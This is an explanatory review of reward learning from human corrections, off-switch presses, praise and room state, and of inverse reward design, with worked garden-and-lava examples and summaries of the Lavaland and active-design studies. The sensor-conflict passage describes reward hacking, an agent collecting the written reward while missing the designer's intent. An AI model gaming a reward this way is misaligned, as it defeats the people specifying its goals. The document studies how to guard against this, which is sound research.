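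The formula for corrections takes the moment of the push as given, although people also choose when to intervene. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that the timing helps a robot guess the goal as soon as a correction begins, but adds little once the robot has seen where the correction ends. They also cite earlier findings that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appears more competent. Assuming that people intervene because the robot's plan is bad would lead to wrong inferences from those interventions.

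The update of Bajcsy and colleagues also treats successive pushes as independent. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, drop this assumption because a person may accept a worse position now to set up a later correction. In their experiments, people were best able to convey what they wanted when the robot interpreted the whole sequence together.

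A person cannot convey some preferences by pushing a robot's arm. Someone who drags the arm away from a laptop may also be moving it away from a cup beside the laptop, so the correction doesn't show which object matters. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person instead rearrange the objects while the robot repeats the same motion. When they moved only the laptop, one of their models learned that the laptop was what mattered, which no model had learned from movements of the arm. The researchers generated all these examples themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users would make such clean edits.

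### Switching off

Pressing the off switch indicates only that the person prefers stopping the robot to letting it continue. If the robot was carrying a tilted mug too fast over a laptop, the person may have disliked the tilt, the speed or the route, and the press doesn't indicate what the robot should have done instead. Jeon and colleagues write that a robot switched off by someone in a panic should infer that its plan had a tragically low reward, but their formula doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the choice set doesn't distinguish a panicked press from a calm one.

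The grounding can also lead the robot to the wrong conclusion. Suppose each step on a rug reduces the reward by 1 for a person who dislikes robots on the rug, and the robot is on the rug with five steps left. If it continues, it will spend one more step there and then leave, but if it stops, it will stay there for all five. Under the formula with beta = 1, a person who dislikes robots on the rug would press the switch with probability 0.02, while someone who does not care would press it with probability 0.5. If the robot started with even odds, the press lowers its belief that the rug matters to about 0.03. The person presumably meant to get the robot off the rug, but the grounding assumes that a stopped robot stays there until the end.

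Baur and colleagues model a stop differently. In their model, the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes accumulate:

P(stop now | not stopped yet) = 1 − exp(−λ · accumulated shortfall)

An action's shortfall is how far its Q-value falls below that of the best available action. Earlier shortfalls may count for less. The constant λ here measures how unforgiving the person is. If λ = 1 and every step has a shortfall of 0.5, counted in full, the chance of a stop is 0.39 at the first step, 0.63 at the second and 0.78 at the third.

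This model uses the timing of the stop, which the choice between "off" and "nothing" does not. But it gives zero probability to stopping a robot that has made no mistakes, so one unnecessary stop would rule out every reward function under which the robot was behaving perfectly. The Boltzmann version would not rule them out, which is an advantage if people sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily.

### Instructions, praise and the state of a room

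The reward of an instruction such as "avoid the rug" is an average over the trajectories that obey it, so it depends on which trajectories the modeller includes. If these include some that wander and never reach the goal, the instruction looks like a poor choice even for someone who cares a lot about the rug. Jeon and colleagues include only trajectories that reach the goal in their illustration.

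A long, exact instruction causes a different problem. Suppose two routes avoid the rug, worth 1 and 0.5, so that "avoid the rug" is worth 0.75 on average. A step-by-step description of the better route is worth 1. If the choice set contains such descriptions, the model treats a person who speaks briefly as having made a mistake, because it attaches no cost to talking. (Comparing an instruction with the others that the speaker could have given is a form of pragmatic inference, which a later section takes up.)

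For reward and punishment, Jeon and colleagues rely on studies showing that people judge a robot relative to their expectations. They therefore model the probability of praise as the logistic function of beta times the reward of what the robot did minus the reward of what the person expected. If the robot does exactly what the person expected, praise and punishment ground to the same trajectory. The probability of praise is then one half for any reward function and any beta, so the robot can learn nothing from the response.

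Oddly, in this model a person who expects the best possible behaviour praises a flawless robot only half the time, because it cannot exceed their expectations, and praises any other robot less often. The robot would also need to know what the person expected, which it usually cannot observe. Baur and colleagues avoid the first problem in their model of ratings, where the person compares a trajectory's reward with fixed cut-off points. A trajectory far above the highest cut-off almost always gets the top rating, even if the rater expected it.

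The last signal is the state of the environment, which requires no action towards the robot. Shah and others (2019) observed that a room people have been living in already reflects their preferences. If a robot finds an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, it can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet. Their method adds up the probabilities of all the human trajectories that could have led to the current state. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those trajectories, put the average in the exponent and normalize over the possible states.

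The two versions can give noticeably different answers. Suppose a person could have crossed the room in four ways, one on the path and three on the carpet. Either they do not care about the carpet, or walking on it lowers their reward by 1. Beta is 1, and the robot considers these two possibilities equally likely before it finds the carpet untouched.

| | Probability of an untouched carpet if the person does not care | Probability if the person cares | Belief that the person cares |
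| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and others | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

In the original method, an untouched carpet is unlikely if the person does not care about it, because most ways of crossing the room would have marked it. The averaged version does not account for the number of ways across the carpet, so it would give the same belief of 0.59 if there were ninety-nine instead of three. Jeon and colleagues state that the two methods would coincide only if a linear function replaced the exponential and every state had the same number of trajectories leading to it.

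### How much the common formula explains

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they had to slightly modify the original methods for switching off, reward and punishment, and the state of the world to fit the common formula. The formula adds more for some signals than for others. Researchers already used it for demonstrations and comparisons. For corrections, Bajcsy and colleagues had already combined the exponential with the deformed trajectory, and restating their method in the common formula drops their effort penalty. For the state of the world, the restatement replaces a working model with a different one, and the carpet example is a reason to prefer the original.

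The strongest argument for the formalism is how it handles switching off. According to Jeon and colleagues, earlier work had not spelled out how a robot could learn a reward from being switched off. Asking what else the person could have done, and what would have happened if they had, produced a formula that anyone can compute and criticise. The rug example exposes a flaw in the grounding, but one that is easy to find because the assumption is written down.

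The general claim that some signal is a reward-rational choice is much harder to test, because the modeller can pick both the choice set and the grounding. If people turned out to punish robots for exceeding expectations, the modeller could swap the two groundings and keep the formula. The claim can be proved wrong only once both the choice set and the grounding are specified. Wang's comparison of different readings of the same 876 corrections tests specific models in this way.

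A robot can learn from several signals without using the same formula for each. Baur and colleagues combine comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops by multiplying their probabilities, although their models of ratings and stops are not Boltzmann choices between trajectories. This requires only the usual independence assumption and a stated probability for each signal under a given reward function.

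## A written reward function as a noisily rational choice

Engineers usually give a robot its task by writing a reward function, and the robot treats whatever they wrote as the definition of success. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how this can go wrong. An engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths but not lava, so her function gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that comes across some may drive into it. The function she wrote is a proxy reward, as distinct from her true reward, which would penalise lava.

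Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward, as it would treat a demonstration or a push. They call inferring the true reward from the proxy inverse reward design. People write reward functions because of what they want, so writing one can have an observation model like any other action.

### The reward design problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) had already studied the forward problem of which reward function is best to build into a learning agent. They define the optimal reward function as the one, from a given set, that leads to the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it in environments drawn from a given distribution. A fitness function scores the agent's whole history.

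This reward function need not resemble the fitness function. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent gains a point of fitness for each step it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. Every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for being thirsty, presumably because the agent had to discover by trial and error that drinking makes eating possible.

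Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapt this definition. In their version, a reward design problem consists of:

- the true reward;
- a world model, which is a Markov decision process without its reward function;
- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write;
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory the robot might follow, given a proxy and the world model.

The designer tries to pick a proxy reward that makes the robot behave well according to the true reward. Singh and colleagues were interested in the agent's limitations, whereas here the designer makes the mistakes. In the inverse problem, the robot has the world model, the set of proxies, the agent model and the designer's chosen proxy, and must infer the true reward from a space of candidates.

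### From three premises to a likelihood

The observation model rests on three premises about the designer. She has a particular training environment in mind. She judges a proxy by the behaviour it produces there, and not by whether its numbers match her values. And she chooses approximately well by the true reward, so that proxies with better training behaviour are exponentially more probable. For a candidate true reward r, this gives

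P(proxy | r) = exp(beta · E[r(ξ) | proxy]) / Σ exp(beta · E[r(ξ) | proxy′])

E averages over the trajectories ξ that the robot would follow in the training environment if it optimised that proxy. The sum runs over every proxy′ the designer could have written. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the choice set is the set of possible proxies, and the grounding maps each one to the robot's training behaviour.

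A proxy's score is the true reward of the behaviour it produces in training, so a penalty of 1 for grass scores the same as a penalty of 50 if the robot takes the same route under both.

For the same reason, the formula can accommodate a designer who deliberately writes a reward other than her true one. Someone who wants the agent of Singh and colleagues to eat as much as possible might well penalise thirst. A robot that took this reward literally would conclude that she cares about water. With an accurate agent model, inverse reward design would infer that she penalised thirst because doing so makes the agent eat more.

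### Grass, dirt and no lava

In a small training garden, the robot can reach its target by taking 6 steps on dirt or 4 steps on grass. Each step has a reward of −1. The designer can write one of two proxies, "penalise grass", which subtracts a further 1 for each grass cell, or "ignore grass". The robot plans perfectly, so it takes the dirt path under the first proxy and the grass path under the second. The designer writes "penalise grass".

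The robot considers four hypotheses about the true reward. Each grass cell carries an extra penalty of 1 or 0, and each lava cell carries an extra penalty of 3 or 0. The robot initially assigns probability 0.25 to each hypothesis and assumes beta = 1.

| Extra cost of grass | Extra cost of lava | True reward of dirt path | True reward of grass path | Probability of writing "penalise grass" | Belief afterwards |
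| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 3 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The robot now gives a probability of 0.88 to grass being bad. Its belief that lava is bad is still 0.5, because the training garden contained no lava and both lava hypotheses predict the same choice. A robot that took the proxy literally would have concluded that lava costs nothing. (What a robot should do with this remaining uncertainty is the subject of the next section.)

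The dirt path is worth −6 under all four hypotheses, so the numerator of the formula is the same for each. The robot learned about grass entirely from the denominator, which includes a term for the grass path that the designer could have had but turned down.

These numbers are for a robot that plans perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer expects a noisy robot that is Boltzmann-rational with respect to the proxy reward, with a rationality coefficient of 1. Under "penalise grass", such a robot would still take the grass path 12% of the time. The expected true rewards of the two proxies then differ by 1.52 instead of 2, and the belief that grass is bad rises only to 0.82.

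In the published reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* from the machine-learning conference NIPS (2017), one reviewer asked whether the method needs this maximum-entropy assumption. It doesn't. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same likelihood with a robot that always follows an optimal trajectory, as in the table. The robot still needs some model of how it would have behaved under each proxy.

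### What one proxy leaves open

Like a demonstration, even a perfectly chosen proxy shows only which of the behaviours available in training is best. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys plane tickets. Its designer would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first writes a reward that penalises only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for layovers, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she stops there. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, which never caused a mistake in training.

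The program can infer from her proxy that the $7 flight was the best one on offer. It learns nothing about how she would rank the others, including whether she would take a cheap overnight flight over an expensive daytime one. Mindermann and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational choice among N proxies has at most N outcomes, whereas there are N! ways to rank them. With five proxies, there are at most 5 outcomes but 120 possible rankings.

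### Two intractable sums

The garden example had two proxies and four hypotheses. With five features and ten possible weights on each, there would be 100,000 proxies. The denominator has a term for each proxy, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to compute each term, because the term depends on what the robot would have done in training under that proxy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the likelihood as doubly intractable because two sums are difficult to compute. One is Z, the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule, and the other is the sum over proxies. Common sampling methods avoid computing Z. The Metropolis algorithm, which Ratner and colleagues use, compares two candidate true rewards at a time, and Z cancels from the comparison. The sum over proxies doesn't cancel, because each true reward scores the proxies' behaviour differently and so has its own denominator. One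 NIPS reviewer initially thought Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had confused the two sums, and raised the score after they clarified the section.

Hoegerman and Losey, in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, describe the same double difficulty for demonstrations and corrections.

If the set of proxies is finite and not too large, the robot can at least avoid repeating the planning, because its training behaviour under a proxy does not depend on the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues plan once for each proxy, store the resulting trajectories and reuse them to evaluate every candidate true reward. For larger sets, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose two approximations.

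#### Sampling alternative proxies

The first replaces the full sum with a sample of proxies. Write w for the weights of the candidate true reward, w_i for the weights of the i-th sampled proxy, and F(w) for the feature totals of the robot's training behaviour when it optimises w. The estimate of the denominator is

Z(w) ≈ exp(beta · w · F(w)) + Σ exp(beta · w · F(w_i))

The first term treats the candidate true reward as one of the proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report only that including it helped in practice, but the garden example suggests why. If the sample contained only "penalise grass", the estimate without the first term would be exp(−6) under every hypothesis, and the belief that grass is bad would stay at 0.5, because the grass path would be missing from the comparison. Including the candidate adds that path for the hypotheses under which grass is harmless, since a robot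 optimising those rewards would take it. The belief then rises to 0.81, much closer to the exact 0.88. In general, no behaviour scores better under a candidate reward than the behaviour that optimises it, so omitting this term risks losing the largest part of the sum.

The term differs between versions of *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The preprint has w · F(w), the conference proceedings have exp(w · F(w)), and a web version has exp(beta · w · F(w)). Only the web version matches the sum the term is meant to approximate. Without the exponential, the estimate in the garden would be a large negative number, such as −6 plus a few terms below 0.02, and so would give negative probabilities. The proceedings version is correct only when beta = 1.

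Ratner and colleagues use a simpler estimate. They draw proxies with all weights between 0 and 1 and average the exponentials, without adding a term for the candidate.

#### Treating the proxy as demonstrations

The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

P(proxy | w) ∝ [exp(w · F(proxy)) / Σ exp(w · F(ξ))]^beta

where F(proxy) is the average feature totals of the robot's training behaviour under the proxy, F(ξ) is the totals of a single trajectory, and the sum covers every trajectory in the training environment. The expression in brackets is the Boltzmann probability of a demonstration with a rationality coefficient of 1. Raising it to the power beta has the same effect as observing that demonstration beta times. In other words, the robot works out what it would have done in training under the proxy, pretends that the designer demonstrated this beta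 times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The more skilled it takes the designer to be, the more demonstrations it imagines.

This takes much less computation, because the robot has to plan with only the proxy the designer wrote. The sum over trajectories can still have an enormous number of terms, but the methods developed for demonstrations apply to it.

In the garden, the approximation is exact because there are two proxies and two trajectories, and each proxy leads to a different trajectory. Adding a 5-step grass detour would make it inexact. The robot would not take the detour under either proxy, so the original formula would still give a probability of 0.88 that grass is bad. The approximation would treat the detour as a trajectory the designer chose not to demonstrate, which would raise the probability to 0.91.

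Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that both versions keep the Boltzmann model's shift invariance, so adding a constant to the features in the training environment does not change the robot's belief.

### Whether designers fit the premises

#### The training environment

To use the formula, the robot needs to know which environment the designer had in mind, and a wrong guess can mislead it about things she never considered. The garden has no lava, but suppose the robot assumes there was also a 5-step route across one lava cell. It would then expect "penalise grass" to send it across the lava, since that proxy doesn't penalise lava and the dirt path takes 6 steps. It would infer that the designer had seen this happen and was satisfied, so the probability it assigns to lava being bad would fall from 0.5 to 0.30.

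The designer can also be wrong about what the robot will do. If she mistakenly thought the grass path was 7 steps long, she would expect the robot to take the dirt path under either proxy, so her choice of proxy would provide no information about grass. But the robot would still update to 0.88. The formula fits best when the designer has run the robot and watched what it did, and worst when she has only imagined what it would do.

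A different problem arises when the designer thinks beyond the training environment. Suppose the set of proxies also includes "penalise lava" and "penalise grass and lava". If she writes the second, she explicitly penalises lava, but the robot's belief that lava is bad stays at 0.5, because in a garden without lava this proxy produces the same behaviour as "penalise grass". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence on principle. They think two reward functions that lead to similar training behaviour should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote.

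That is sensible for a weight she never thought about, which may be an accident of how she built the function, but it's hard to defend for a penalty she added on purpose. One could instead assume she imagined an environment with lava, but then the robot has to infer from the proxy which environments she imagined.

The set of proxies is an implicit choice set, and as with any such set, the robot may get it wrong. Suppose it contains "penalise grass", "ignore grass" and "penalise grass and lava", but not "penalise lava". After the designer writes "penalise grass", the robot's belief that grass is bad is then 0.81 instead of 0.88, because two of the three proxies lead to the dirt path and split probability between them. The belief changes only because the number of ways to write down the same behaviour has changed, while the garden and the designer's action are the same. When all four proxies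 are available, the belief returns to 0.88.

#### Independent errors

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model assumes independent errors, and they leave systematic errors to later work. Independence matters especially when the robot combines several proxies. Ratner and colleagues have the designer write a separate reward function for each training environment, then multiply the resulting likelihoods. Multiplying them is valid only if she writes each proxy based on the true reward and the environment in front of her, without regard to the others.

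If she writes "penalise grass" separately for five gardens like the one above, the robot's belief that grass is bad rises to 0.99995. But if she wrote the first function with care and copied it into the other four, the copies add no information and the belief should still be 0.88. People who tune one environment after another are likely to reuse settings that worked, and the robot will then be too confident.

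#### The prior and the form of the reward

One of the NIPS reviewers also complained that the paper did not address the choice of prior. This choice matters more for inverse reward design than for many other methods, because the prior alone determines what the robot believes about anything absent from training. The robot's belief of 0.5 about lava is the one it started with. If it had started at 0.01, it would have stayed there, and the robot would be almost as unconcerned about lava as one that took the proxy literally. Inverse reward design identifies which parts of the reward the proxy leaves unsettled, but it doesn't determine what the robot should believe about them.

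The prior must also include the true reward, or something close to it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. A robot that considers only lava penalties of 3 and 0 can't conclude that the penalty is 100. It may also settle on the wrong explanation if the right one is missing. The designer might have preferred the dirt path because the grass path runs past a neighbour's window. If none of the robot's hypotheses involves windows, it will still become 88% confident that grass is bad. It will then avoid lawns everywhere but not windows.

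Linear rewards make such gaps more likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives the colour of each cell as red, green and blue values instead of a label for its terrain. In their maps, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. On a screen, pure yellow is full red plus full green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the three values, with lava worth −3 and grass worth −1, the target has to be worth −4. No weights can make the target good and both lava and grass bad, so the robot could not learn the true reward from any amount of evidence.

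The 2017 method assumes linear rewards, but the likelihood does not require them. Mindermann and colleagues keep the proxies linear so that a designer can understand them, but allow the true reward to take any form for which the robot can do Bayesian inference. This works because the likelihood depends only on the behaviour a proxy produces. In their simulations, repeated choices among linear proxies were enough to recover a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms, which make the value of one feature depend on another.

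#### Evidence from people

Neither study tested the premises on real designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used proxies picked at random or fixed in advance, and Mindermann and colleagues simulated the designer with the same likelihood that the robot used for inference.

Ratner and colleagues asked people to write reward functions. In one study, 30 participants used sliders to set the weights for five grid worlds, either one world at a time or all five together. A second study used a seven-jointed robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Averaged over the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time, and participants rated its ease of use 84.6% higher. Planning with the average of the rewards inferred from the separate designs also led to 69.8% less regret in new test environments than planning with the jointly designed reward. The researchers measured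 regret against a true reward that they had chosen themselves. In further experiments, the advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. Otherwise, the two methods performed about equally well.

These results are good evidence that the likelihood can usefully combine reward functions written by people. They are weaker evidence about how people design rewards on their own. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the trajectory that the true reward would produce and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. Participants therefore had a known training environment and had to judge their proxies by the resulting behaviour.

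## Acting on the uncertainty that inverse reward design leaves

After reading the proxy "penalise grass", the robot in the garden example still assigns a probability of 0.5 to lava having an extra penalty of 3. Suppose the designer sends it to a new garden, where it can reach the target in 4 steps by crossing one lava cell, or in 6 steps on dirt. Each step has a reward of −1, as before.

| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava is bad | Average | Worst case |
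| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 steps, one on lava | −4 | −7 | −5.5 | −7 |
| 6 steps on dirt | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

### What averaging leaves out

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected reward of a trajectory is

E[w · F(ξ)] = E[w] · F(ξ)

so the plan depends only on the average weights. As *Inverse Reward Design* points out, maximising expected reward is then the same as planning with one reward function, the mean of the belief, and the uncertainty drops out. The robot in the new garden behaves exactly as if it knew that lava costs 1.5. It would do the same if it thought lava almost certainly harmless but gave a probability of 0.01 to a penalty of 150.

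Averaging still differs from taking the proxy literally, because the proxy gives lava no penalty. If the penalty under the bad hypothesis were 5 instead of 3, the lava route would average −6.5 and the averaging robot would take the detour too. The two approaches treat lava the same way when the robot initially thinks unfamiliar terrain is as likely to be good as bad, because the average weight is then zero.

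If the robot's probabilities are right, the cautious detour earns 0.5 less on average than crossing the lava, by the designer's own values. The argument for the detour is that those probabilities deserve little trust, since they come entirely from the prior. Worst-case planning depends less on the probabilities, but it still depends on which hypotheses the robot considers. If the largest penalty in those hypotheses were 1, the worst case for the lava route would be −5, and a robot planning for the worst case would also cross.

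### Two worst-case planners

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weight vectors w_1, …, w_N from the robot's belief and choose the trajectory that does best under the least favourable of them. They try two versions. The first picks one worst vector for the whole trajectory, and the second picks a new one at every time step:

whole trajectory: maximise over ξ the value of min_i [w_i · F(ξ)]

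per time step: maximise over ξ the value of Σ_t min_i [w_i · f(s_t)]

Here f(s_t) is the feature vector of the state at step t. The per-step version is easy to solve because the minimum gives each state a fixed reward, and the robot can plan as usual. In the whole-trajectory version, the reward doesn't split into a sum over states, so ordinary planning methods don't apply directly.

The two planners can disagree when there is a second unfamiliar terrain, such as ice. Suppose the sample contains two hypotheses. In one, lava carries an extra penalty of 3 and ice is harmless, and in the other the reverse is true. A 4-step route crosses one cell of each, and a dirt route takes 8 steps. The short route is worth −7 under either hypothesis, so the whole-trajectory planner chooses it over the dirt route, which is worth −8. The per-step planner subtracts 3 for the lava and 3 for the ice, gets −10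 for the short route, and takes the dirt route.

If exactly one of the two terrains is harmful, the per-step planner guards against an impossible case. But the robot's beliefs may also allow for both being harmful, and the sample may have missed that combination, in which case −10 is the correct worst case. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step version substantially more robust. They suggest this is because it only needs each terrain to be bad under some sampled vector, whereas the other version needs a single vector under which all of them are bad at once.

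Working from a sample also makes the robot's caution depend on the sample's size. If the robot gives lava a 1% chance of being bad, ten independent draws include a hypothesis that lava is bad about 10% of the time, and a hundred draws include one about 63% of the time. Once that hypothesis is in the sample, it counts as much as one with a probability of 50%.

### The reference point

Choices reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level, so a planner's decision should not depend on where zero is set. Subtracting the reward of a reference trajectory doesn't affect a planner that maximizes average reward across hypotheses, because every trajectory's average shifts by the same amount. It can affect a planner that maximizes worst-case reward, because the reference trajectory's reward can differ between hypotheses, and subtracting it can then change which hypothesis is worst for a given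 trajectory.

In the new garden, the choice of reference can reverse the decision.

| What the robot subtracts under each hypothesis | Lava route, worst case | Dirt route, worst case | Route taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −7 | −6 | Dirt |
| The reward of the lava route | 0 | −2 | Lava |
| The reward of the 6-step dirt path from training | −1 | 0 | Dirt |
| The log of the summed exponentials of both routes' rewards | −1.31 | −2.13 | Lava |

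The second row is unacceptable because the robot would cross the lava however large the possible penalty. The lava route scores 0 by definition, while the dirt route scores −2 if lava is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in general, an action with all its features set to zero wins unless some alternative beats it under every sampled weight vector.

*Inverse Reward Design* compares three references. One is the initial state, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when the hypotheses disagree about everything else. Another is the robot's training behaviour under the proxy, as in the third row, which draws it towards trajectories like those it would have followed in training.

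The third reference is the log of the normalizing sum, as in the last row. Each score is then the log probability that a Boltzmann-rational person with those weights and beta = 1 would take the route. This reference compares a route with the other available routes. The robot crosses the lava because it would lose 2 by taking a needless detour but only 1 by crossing mistakenly. If the possible penalty were 10, it would take the dirt route.

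The training reference worked best in the tests reported in *Inverse Reward Design*. The paper attributes this to the similarity of the training and test maps, which usually lets the robot find a trajectory like those it knew. It predicts that the right choice of reference will vary with the situation.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole procedure in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, targets and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They ran inverse reward design with each of its two approximations, one that samples alternative proxies and one that treats the proxy as demonstrations. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared the results with those of a robot that optimised the proxy literally.

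In the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, which was missing from the training map.

The sensor-conflict condition modelled reward hacking, in which an agent collects the written reward without doing what the designer wanted. The robot had two sensors, each with features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in training, so the designer could put the weight on either one and get the same behaviour. In the test maps, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally would head for the lava if that reward relied on the first sensor. Under inverse reward design, a reward that relies on the second sensor is just as likely, so a cautious robot goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

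In both conditions, the robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less than the literal robot did.

The remaining conditions were harder because no feature stood for lava. The robot observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on the hidden terrain. The designer wanted to give targets +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and forgot about lava. In one condition, she fitted a linear reward directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and defined the reward in terms of its output.

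With raw numbers, the results were much like those with explicit terrain features. Many reward functions fit the familiar terrains equally well but assign different rewards to a cell with unfamiliar numbers, so the worst-case reward for that cell is low. With the classifier, every method did worse. The classifier has to give lava one of the three familiar labels, and there is a fair chance that it will label at least one lava cell as a target. Inverse reward design then works from these labels, which makes it harder to recover the uncertainty about lava.

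The experiments are good evidence that the inference and the planner work together as intended in small worlds, but they don't measure how much caution hurts the robot's performance. They report the share of runs that enter lava, which would be zero for a robot that never moved and doesn't reflect missed targets or long detours. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planner by comparing versions on the feature sets of the first two conditions, so the results for those conditions may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

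In "Inverse Reward Design", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids whatever its designer did not foresee will avoid lava, but also a giant pot of gold. They expect that the remedy will be to use the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### Asking the designer to compare proxies

If the robot in the garden could find out for certain whether lava is bad before setting off, it would earn −4 half the time and −6 the other half, an average of −5. Without asking, the cautious robot earns −6 and the averaging robot −5.5. Asking therefore gains the first robot 1 and the second 0.5, and a robot should ask if the designer's time is worth less than that gain.

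Mindermann and colleagues turn reward design into a series of such questions. In their method, active inverse reward design, the program offers a small set of proxies and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The program then updates its belief with the usual likelihood, but with only the offered proxies in the denominator. This shortens the sum and avoids the limit that a single proxy reveals only the best available behaviour. For example, the ticket-buying program whose designer forgot about overnight flights can offer her two proxies that both ignore layovers. One leads it to buy the $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her preference for the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

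The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

where H is entropy. The first term measures how unsure the program is about the answer. The second subtracts the part of that uncertainty that comes from the designer's own noise. In the original garden, asking the designer to choose between "penalise grass" and "ignore grass" has a gain of about 0.47 bits. Asking her to choose between "penalise grass" and "penalise grass and lava" has a gain of 0, because without lava both lead to the same path and she can only guess. The program would be completely unsure of her answer, and would learn nothing from it.

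Searching all possible questions takes a lot of computation, since a pool of 100 proxies contains about 75 million sets of five. Mindermann and colleagues build each set greedily, adding whichever proxy raises the gain most, which takes around 500 evaluations. In their tests, this did as well as searching 10,000 random sets.

"Active Inverse Reward Design" also proposes feature queries, in which the designer adjusts the weights of one or a few features, for instance with sliders, while the program fixes the other weights at values that make her answer informative. A single query covers many proxy reward functions without her having to inspect each one.

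The tests used two simulated tasks. In one, the program chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, an agent moved through a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. The program asked 20 questions per run, and the researchers then measured regret in 100 new environments, planning with the mean of the belief rather than the worst case. After as few as five questions, even small questions chosen at random led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design. Larger questions did better on the first query, because the program had not yet found the best training behaviour. Small questions overtook them later, when the remaining uncertainty was about how the designer would rank worse options.

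A planner that relies on the robot's uncertainty can fail when the robot is confident in the wrong reward. In one result, the true reward included interactions between features but the program assumed a linear reward, and its belief narrowed while its regret stayed high. A worst-case planner would give no protection here, because the program had already ruled out the rewards under which its plan would do badly.

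Mindermann and colleagues simulated all the answers, and their simulated designer was no less accurate when choosing from a larger set. They also acknowledge that their questions cannot reveal the weight of a feature missing from the training environment. The questions can reveal the weight of lava, for example, only if the designer sees a garden that contains some.

### Adding environments

A designer can cover more features by writing a separate proxy reward for each of several environments. In the user studies by Ratner and colleagues, this led to lower regret than writing one proxy for all of them.

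Separate design could have helped in two ways. It divided up the task, and the robot treated the separate proxies as evidence instead of optimising them literally. To separate these effects, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the jointly designed proxy. This lowered its regret, but separate design still did significantly better, so at least part of the benefit came from dividing up the task.

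Further experiments, with 20 people per condition, tested which environments are useful. Designers took longer on worlds where few reward functions produced the desired route, but the resulting belief led to lower regret, presumably because those worlds rule out more wrong reward functions. When the number of worlds varied from 3 to 9, separate design had lower regret overall, but it clearly saved time only with 5 worlds.

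Like Mindermann and colleagues, Ratner and colleagues plan with the mean of the belief. That is reasonable if the environments together contain everything that matters.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let the robot pick the next environment. After each proxy, the robot updates its belief and searches a set of candidate environments for the one where a new proxy would be most informative. It then asks the designer for that proxy. The designer can write one for that environment alone or revise a single proxy to work in all the environments so far.

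In the running example, the robot might propose the new garden, with its lava shortcut. If the designer responds with a penalty that makes the robot take the dirt route, the robot's belief that lava is bad rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles, with a reward made of six features. They compared it with picking environments at random and picking the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the environments the robot chose led to significantly lower regret on new roads. The useful environments often did not look hard. In one, there were only two other vehicles on the road, but the current reward made the car crash.

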